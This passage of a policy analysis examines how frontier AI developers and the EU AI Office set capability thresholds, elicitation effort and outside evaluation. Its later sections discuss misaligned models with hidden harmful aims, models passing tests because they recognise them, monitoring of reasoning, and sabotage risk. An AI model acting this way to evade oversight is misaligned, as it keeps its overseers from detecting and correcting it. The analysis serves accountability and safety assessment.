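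These minimums would help the Commission against a company that gives the model one attempt per task. If the company's scenario describes a gang that can retry freely, the Commission can argue that the test did not match the scenario. That is simpler than relying on the undefined "state of the art" in Article 55. UK AISI's results with 50 million tokens would also make it hard to defend a limit of 2.5 million as state of the art for cyber tests.

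But the signatory writes the scenarios, and they only have to be "appropriate". A signatory that describes a lone novice with an ordinary subscription has to match a lower minimum than one that describes a professional gang. The state-of-the-art requirement still applies to both, so choosing a weak attacker doesn't excuse weak elicitation, but it removes the more concrete of the two standards.

Elsewhere, the chapter does describe an attacker precisely. In its provisions on protecting a model's weights from theft, "non-state external threats" means attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At AISI's average cost of about $10 for a run with 50 million tokens, a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 runs. The same definition, or one for a weaker group, would have given evaluators a reference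 point for their elicitation effort.

### Staff, time and records

Under the Code, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A PhD or three years' work in a relevant field would indicate this, as would having designed a well-regarded evaluation method. Teams must have adequate computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning.

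The appendix's only figure for time is an example: 20 business days or more should be enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests for most risks and methods. Those four weeks would have covered the first two tiers of testing that UK AISI was piloting in 2024, but not a third tier lasting several weeks. The figure is not a minimum, and meeting it does not ensure thorough testing, since a team could still allow only one attempt per task.

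The chapter is more specific about what signatories must document. Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report that describes how evaluators conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources they had. The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of the fully elicited model.

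At least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs must accompany each relevant evaluation. This is a small number for finding faults. If 10% of a large set of runs contain a refusal that lowered the score, the chance that five samples include at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With 30 samples the chance would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so an official who suspects a problem isn't limited to the first five.

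The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. The summary must include a high-level description of the results but can leave out the number of attempts or tokens.

### When a company can do without an outside evaluator

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exemptions. One exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, so the same model could be exempt for biological risks but not for cyberattacks.

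The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that has since passed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
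- It scores no higher than the reference on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

This spares outsiders from spending weeks testing a smaller, cheaper version of a model that others have already examined. A company's new flagship would rarely qualify, because it usually scores well above its predecessors. But a similarly safe model that has passed the company's own full assessment can become the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up without any outsider testing them. Small increases could also add up in the Frontier Model Forum's comparisons with earlier models.

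The other exemption is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it. The company must justify any use of either exemption in its model report.

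A large developer would probably find it hard to argue that no suitable outside evaluators exist. Experts from 19 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on qualifications for outside evaluators in July 2026, and participants were selected partly for their experience of high-quality evaluations. Some of them may be too busy, too close to a developer or too specialised, so a developer could still fail to find an evaluator for a particular risk.

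### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks.

For each of the four risks, the company defines risk tiers in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company describes which safeguards each tier would require and how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable after it has added a safety margin.

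A company might set a cyber tier at a 50% success rate in capturing a simulated corporate network. If its model succeeds in 35% of attempts, adding a margin of 10 percentage points leaves the model below the tier, while adding 20 puts it above. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to allow for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail, but the company chooses how large it is. The company also chooses the tier, so a rival with the same results and the same 20-point margin could set its tier at 80% and place its model below it.

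The company must have its framework approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It can change the tiers later, but it must log each change and the reason for it. The log gives the AI Office a way to notice if the company changed a tier after a bad result. NIST's 2025 draft would let a developer choose its tolerance at the end without such a record.

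The AI Office receives the framework and the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. Officials can challenge a poor justification, but the provider does not need their approval before putting the model on sale.

| Question | Article 55 | The Code | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Systemic risks, broadly defined | Four named risks and any others the company identifies, tested with and without safeguards | Scenarios and tasks |
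| Elicitation effort | "State of the art" | State of the art, and at least equal to likely attackers and expected uses | The attacker, attempts and tokens |
| Threshold | Blank | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The level of each tier |
| Pass criterion | Blank | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin | The rule and the margin |
| Who judges? | The provider; the Commission can test too | The provider, with an outside evaluator unless exempt; the AI Office sees the evidence | The evaluator |

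### Why the final text has so few numbers

Earlier drafting plans included key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a company has kept a commitment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

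The chairs' drafting principles suggest why. They wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and thought that avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics" would help. A company can run a required number of tests, for example, without learning much from them. The chairs also wanted a text that the AI Office could apply to new models, and thought that companies should be free to use less burdensome methods if these were at least as safe. But they also wanted the measures to be specific, so that companies would have "a clear understanding of how to meet" them.

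The concern about circumvention is a good reason to leave out crude indicators, but it doesn't fully explain the missing figures on elicitation, because the final text includes many figures on other subjects. For example, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security where appropriate, and keep documentation for ten years. Figures in a code also wouldn't have to last as long as figures in a statute. The chairs recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

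Critics have since objected to how much the companies decide. GovAI argues that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological evaluations hard to compare, even for the AI Office. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office is enforcing definitions that providers partly set themselves. In Martino Lena's view, a company makes a judgment call when it decides what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, but it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

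The point about disclosure is only partly right for signatories, because they must record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, and show these to the AI Office on request. The point is more accurate about what the public can see. GovAI's objection is harder to answer, since officials could receive a complete account of two tests and still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

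### What the AI Office clarified in 2026

The chairs wanted the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing guidance, and it has begun to do so, mostly on who should manage and evaluate risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on responsibilities inside a company and provides a detailed checklist. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the July workshop, where the office presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The office says these are its current views and may change.

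Enforcement has started too. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

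As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have published guidance on what state-of-the-art elicitation requires, or a decision that a particular test fell short of it. It has asked about the state of the art in a narrower area, embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued on 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on these evaluations. The office will combine the proposals into one document for participants to comment on. It could use the same procedure to ask how many attempts and tokens a cyber test needs, then publish the answer as guidance and revise it when models improve.

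## How have developers filled in what the rules left open?

Companies that sign the EU Code must write down their thresholds and how they will apply them, but they choose both. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all set thresholds for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it is better to compare the three on biological weapons.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

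The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's model reports call the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons.

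Footnotes to CB-2 specify that the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the specialists the model would replace number in the hundreds, and that the damage would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. These details help an evaluator design a test, but a controlled experiment would need many participants from a very small group.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making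 known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

None of the three documents gives a test score that would show whether a model has reached these levels. Anthropic says it cannot yet provide "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine this. Its experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" then make the final decision. The board and a separate trust that appoints some directors must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks.

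Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches a threshold, staff study how close it is to the critical level, and if they decide it is still far away, they may move the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a biology test and a model scores 65%. Staff might find that the test was easier than they had thought and raise the threshold to 75%. That could be a sound correction, but outsiders would need to know the reasons for it to tell whether it was made for convenience.

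An "appropriate governance function" at Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may take into account that other companies' public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

### What they disclose about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the EU Code's standard to compare what eight developers had reported about elicitation, for one model each. For five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), it entered "Not Mentioned". Some of those models, such as Meta's Llama 4, came out before the Code did. A company may also do work that it does not report, but readers had no basis for judging how hard these five had tried to elicit their models' capabilities.

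The other three had disclosed more. Anthropic reported that it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five attempts per question on a long-form virology test, revised prompts after studying failures, and used versions of the model that rarely refuse. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These differences could be large enough to change a verdict. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score about 72% with 12 attempts and over 99% with 50. Google DeepMind also reported two ways of dividing the time in its tests of AI research ability:

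43 runs × 45 minutes ≈ 32 hours

16 runs × 2 hours = 32 hours

A reader can use this to see whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones. OpenAI's report gave less detail on other techniques. It stated that OpenAI used extra training, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, but not which tests used them, so a reader couldn't tell whether a model with a low biology score had attempted the questions.

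| Developer | Threshold for help to non-experts | Elicitation effort | Pass criterion | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | No minimum in the policy; reports list techniques and some attempt counts | An overall argument, with no fixed score | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computing; reports give some attempt counts | Alert thresholds, then analysis | An unnamed "governance function" |
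| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help to novices, against 2021 tools | Attempt counts for some tests; other techniques "where relevant" | Test results and expert judgement | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |

The Future of Life Institute's comparison recorded only whether companies disclosed their techniques. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the companies' reasoning in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI, for example, judged its model o3 to be below the High threshold even though it matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and did not explain why those scores were reassuring. Stein-Perlman found the same omission in reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and argued that all three companies were underestimating their models because their elicitation was weak.

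McCaslin and colleagues proposed a remedy in *STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows the standard describes what each test measures, how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results affected the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman found that last item missing. STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could follow it closely and still use a weak test.

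Developers have conceded part of this criticism. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. Google DeepMind's framework also says that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

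### What changed after 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included using 1% of computing power for elicitation. It also called for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, to warn Anthropic well before further scaling brought a model to the threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because specific methods could become outdated and nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence. It also disclosed that some tests in the first year had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

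The argument that methods become outdated is weaker for the 1% figure than for a particular technique, because a company can spend a fixed share of its computing on whichever methods work best at the time.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

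Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It would also delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained.

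In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". This lets it apply safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. A critique on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but called the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and names no decision-maker.

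OpenAI has kept its 2025 framework and added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk tiers cover the four risks named in the EU Code. Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. Keeping the documents separate probably matters in California, where the penalty is for breaking the framework a developer publishes under the law. A company could weaken its better-known voluntary policy without changing the document the attorney general can enforce.

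### A threshold that moved before a difficult verdict

Anthropic revised CB-2, its test for advanced weapons, on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The test is now whether a model can replace a rare specialist, whereas under the 2025 policy it was whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

The new wording soon mattered for the assessment of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same report, it said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can do that without replacing a world-leading specialist, so the verdict is consistent with the current threshold. Under the 2025 wording, the same finding would have been a strong reason to conclude that the model had reached the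 threshold.

Anthropic may have been right to change the threshold. A well-funded team can save a lot of time with a good assistant and still fail because nobody on it can design the weapon. But the change makes verdicts from 2025 and 2026 hard to compare. A company could show the effect of such a change by reporting what the verdict on one or two models would have been under the old wording.

Later verdicts depended on this one. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and so treated it as CB-1 but not CB-2. The Frontier Model Forum accepts comparison with an earlier model as a form of assessment, but such a comparison repeats any mistake made about the earlier model. If Anthropic had been wrong about Mythos 5, even an accurate comparison would have given the wrong answer for Opus 5.

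Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against the CB-2 threshold again and concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model did not reach it. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed that decision, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 report of 28 May. Anthropic also based its conclusion partly on tests run by people.

Once a model has reached CB-1, much of the protection comes from its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap at the time, and capability scores would not have revealed it.

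### How OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a danger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

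OpenAI had tested Astra over the previous few days and found significant advances in hacking and in writing software as an agent. Experts assessed the results, and the night before the announcement, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The decision affected OpenAI's internal work, because its framework requires safeguards against Critical capabilities during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

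An outsider could not reproduce the reasoning that led from the test results to the verdict. The announcement gives no scores, tasks, numbers of attempts or token limits, and it does not report what the experts thought. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI had tried Astra on 20 hardened systems and it had broken into one. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from about 1% to 24%. Someone would then have to decide whether breaking into 24% of such systems counts as "many", which the definition does not settle.

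A company needs less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold than to say the model "has not reached" it, and if the caution proves unnecessary, the result is an expensive delay. OpenAI's caution is therefore reasonable even though it published so little. The missing details would matter more if OpenAI later decided that Astra was below Critical, because it would need to show that a serious attempt at elicitation had failed, and the announcement does not specify what result would be enough. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and said it was unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough.

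METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for a more measurable cyber threshold that a developer could use. A model would cross it by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not present the draft as its ideal framework. The wording defines a pass far better than "many hardened systems" does, but the developer must still choose the computing budget. UK AISI's results suggest that the same model could score below METR's threshold with a small token budget and well above it with a large one.

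### METR's review: a sound verdict on weak evidence

Misalignment is harder to test than knowledge of biology, because the evaluator has to work out what a model would do when nobody is checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that known misalignment would do little harm and that undetected, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern how well monitoring and security would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

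In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

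METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

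These findings are compatible. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence is not evidence that there is no fire, even when that conclusion is correct.

Some invented numbers show how this works for a model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has hidden harmful aims, that testing would expose such aims half the time, and that a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it has harmful aims falls only to:

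(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053

Suppose a model with such aims has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it is not skilled enough to avoid being caught. The overall risk is 0.053 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,900. The risk is this low almost entirely because the model lacks skill. If its successor passes the same tests but would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 0.053 × 0.50, or about 1 in 38. If the tests exposed harmful aims 95% of the time, the risk from the successor would be about 1 in 360.

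Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, but Anthropic expects to need other evidence as risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this other evidence was not yet ready in August 2026, which is a serious problem if capabilities keep rising quickly.

Adding arguments helps only if they can fail separately. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, which draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and direct tests of their alignment. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 4% when their errors are unrelated, but it can be as high as 20% when they share a flaw. One such flaw could be that models behave well because they recognise a test, which would distort both the tests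 of current models and the experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case.

### Had Anthropic's models crossed the research threshold?

METR went further in its disagreement over Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²).

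On 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if the rate would have halved because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools doubled it again, the threshold would not be met because the measured rate would be unchanged. Anthropic aims to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it acknowledges that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

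In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

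METR had much more access for this work than for its October review, including extensive non-public data. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check how METR weighed it. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

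Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed it, so its decision can determine whether a review is required. The company has invited reviews without being obliged to, but the threshold would be a more useful trigger for outside scrutiny if someone else also had a say in whether a model had crossed it.

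### Could every company use the same number?

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

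Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (the geometric mean) that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general. Calculating perplexity also takes little compute and requires no human graders, attempt limits or expert panel.

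Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

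A bigger token budget or a better scaffold can make a model a far more capable attacker without changing how well it predicts text. Companies under a perplexity limit could therefore keep making their systems more capable, and reinforcement learning would be an obvious way to do it.

A company could easily game perplexity because it would only have to make its model look worse at prediction. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 90%. An engineer could lower that to 60% in the model's output, which would raise the perplexity on that word from 1.1 to 1.7. The model would still rank the same word first and could be just as useful to an attacker.

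Even honest companies would have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. If two models give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 4,096, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 16 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would solve this. Choosing the passage is harder, since it must be text that none of the companies has trained on. The figures OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measure how well its models predict OpenAI's code, which its rivals do not have.

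Perplexity, like the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order and California's law, is only loosely related to the harm that a limit is meant to prevent. CB-2 describes the harm much better, but Anthropic needed expert judgement and two rounds of testing to apply it to its own models, and it acknowledged uncertainty. Rival companies would have to agree on the tests and the elicitation effort, as well as the wording, before they could share a threshold like that.

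## Who besides the developer checks the result?

Checking a model involves four separate jobs: setting the method (the tasks, the elicitation effort and the pass criterion), running the test, reviewing the developer's evidence, and deciding what follows, such as a release, a delay or more safeguards. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic kept the other three jobs. METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning about risk but had no power to change Anthropic's decisions.

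California's law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Readers also need to know what those evaluators did, because "third-party testing" could mean anything from reading a report to attacking the model for a month.

### Assessors that the developer invites

Most private checking happens at a developer's request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member firms use outside assessors, and groups the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

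Take the earlier example of a model that scored 46% on laboratory questions. Suppose its developer has a threshold of 50% and concludes that the model can't give meaningful help with biological weapons. An outsider could confirm this in three ways:

- **Replication.** The assessor runs the same questions again with the same prompts and marking. This can reveal a faulty grader, or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt.
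- **Methodology review.** The assessor reads the test's design without running it, and might object that the questions measure textbook knowledge more than laboratory skill. The assessor would miss faults that appear only when the test runs.
- **Holistic review.** The assessor examines whether a score of 46% supports the developer's conclusion about weapons. METR's reviews of Anthropic were closest to this.

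In all three, the assessor works mostly within the developer's method. If the developer tried only weak prompts, a faithful replication will reproduce the low score. A robustness assessment is a better check on elicitation effort because the assessor chooses the method and may write new questions, build a different scaffold or try to get past the safeguards.

In supplementation, the developer brings in expertise or staff it lacks. A company that pays virologists to write its test questions can accurately report that third parties were involved, even though none of them checked its conclusion.

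The developer decides when to bring in an outside assessor and how thorough the assessment should be. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, it suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough. This saves effort, but the developer judges the distance by its own tests, so a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will tend to order a light check when it needs a thorough one.

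Assessors are also limited by their access. To replicate a test, they may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this access is often hard to arrange, and sometimes impossible if it would expose company secrets. It also notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors' results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards.

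#### Who controls publication

A developer that can veto a review can choose which reviews the public sees. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but didn't. However, it redacted key evidence from METR's work on automated research.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a model really is above a threshold, and each of three independent assessors has a 70% chance of finding that out. The chance that at least one of them wrongly clears the model is:

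1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If the developer publishes only favourable reviews, the public will see an outside assessor clear this dangerous model about two times in three, even though each assessor is usually right. Developers could prevent this by announcing each assessment before it starts and agreeing to let the assessor publish its conclusion, with redactions only for material that would help attackers or competitors. Readers would then at least notice if a review was missing.

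### How much of the model an assessor can see

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common vocabulary for what developers give outsiders. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine the first two into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
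|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals, including extra training | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

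More access can make the same test more precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator with AL1 access sees only right or wrong on each attempt, and after 100 attempts still has an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

An evaluator with AL2 access may be able to read the 30% directly from the model's token probabilities. This works best for short answers. If the model reasons at length first, its answer depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator still has to run it many times.

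AL1 can still be useful. As Charnock and colleagues define it, it can include querying a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which shows the model's limits better than the public product does. But an AL1 evaluator can't train the model further, and so would have missed the best-hidden coding abilities in *The Elicitation Game*.

The EU Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless an exemption applies, and to give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This mapping fits awkwardly with the Code's rules on elicitation, which list fine-tuning among the state-of-the-art techniques. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator can fine-tune a model only with white-box access, which comes at AL3, so an outsider with AL2 access would need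 the developer to do the fine-tuning.

The time evaluators get with a model can matter as much as their access to it. The private evaluator Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In 2024, UK AISI's automated tests alone could take longer than that. Its tools have probably become faster since, but a week still leaves little time to study the model's failed attempts and improve the scaffold.

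Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Assessors who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators could also analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. Some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow for large computations, so AL3 access currently requires considerable trust.

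The levels would make disclosures easier to compare. "An outside evaluator tested the model with AL1 access for four days" is far more informative than "an outside evaluator tested the model". Developers could start reporting the access level and length of testing immediately, since neither reveals anything about how to misuse a model.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Unlike private reviewers of documents, UK AISI and the American centre CAISI design and run their own tests. Both need a developer's consent to test a model before release.

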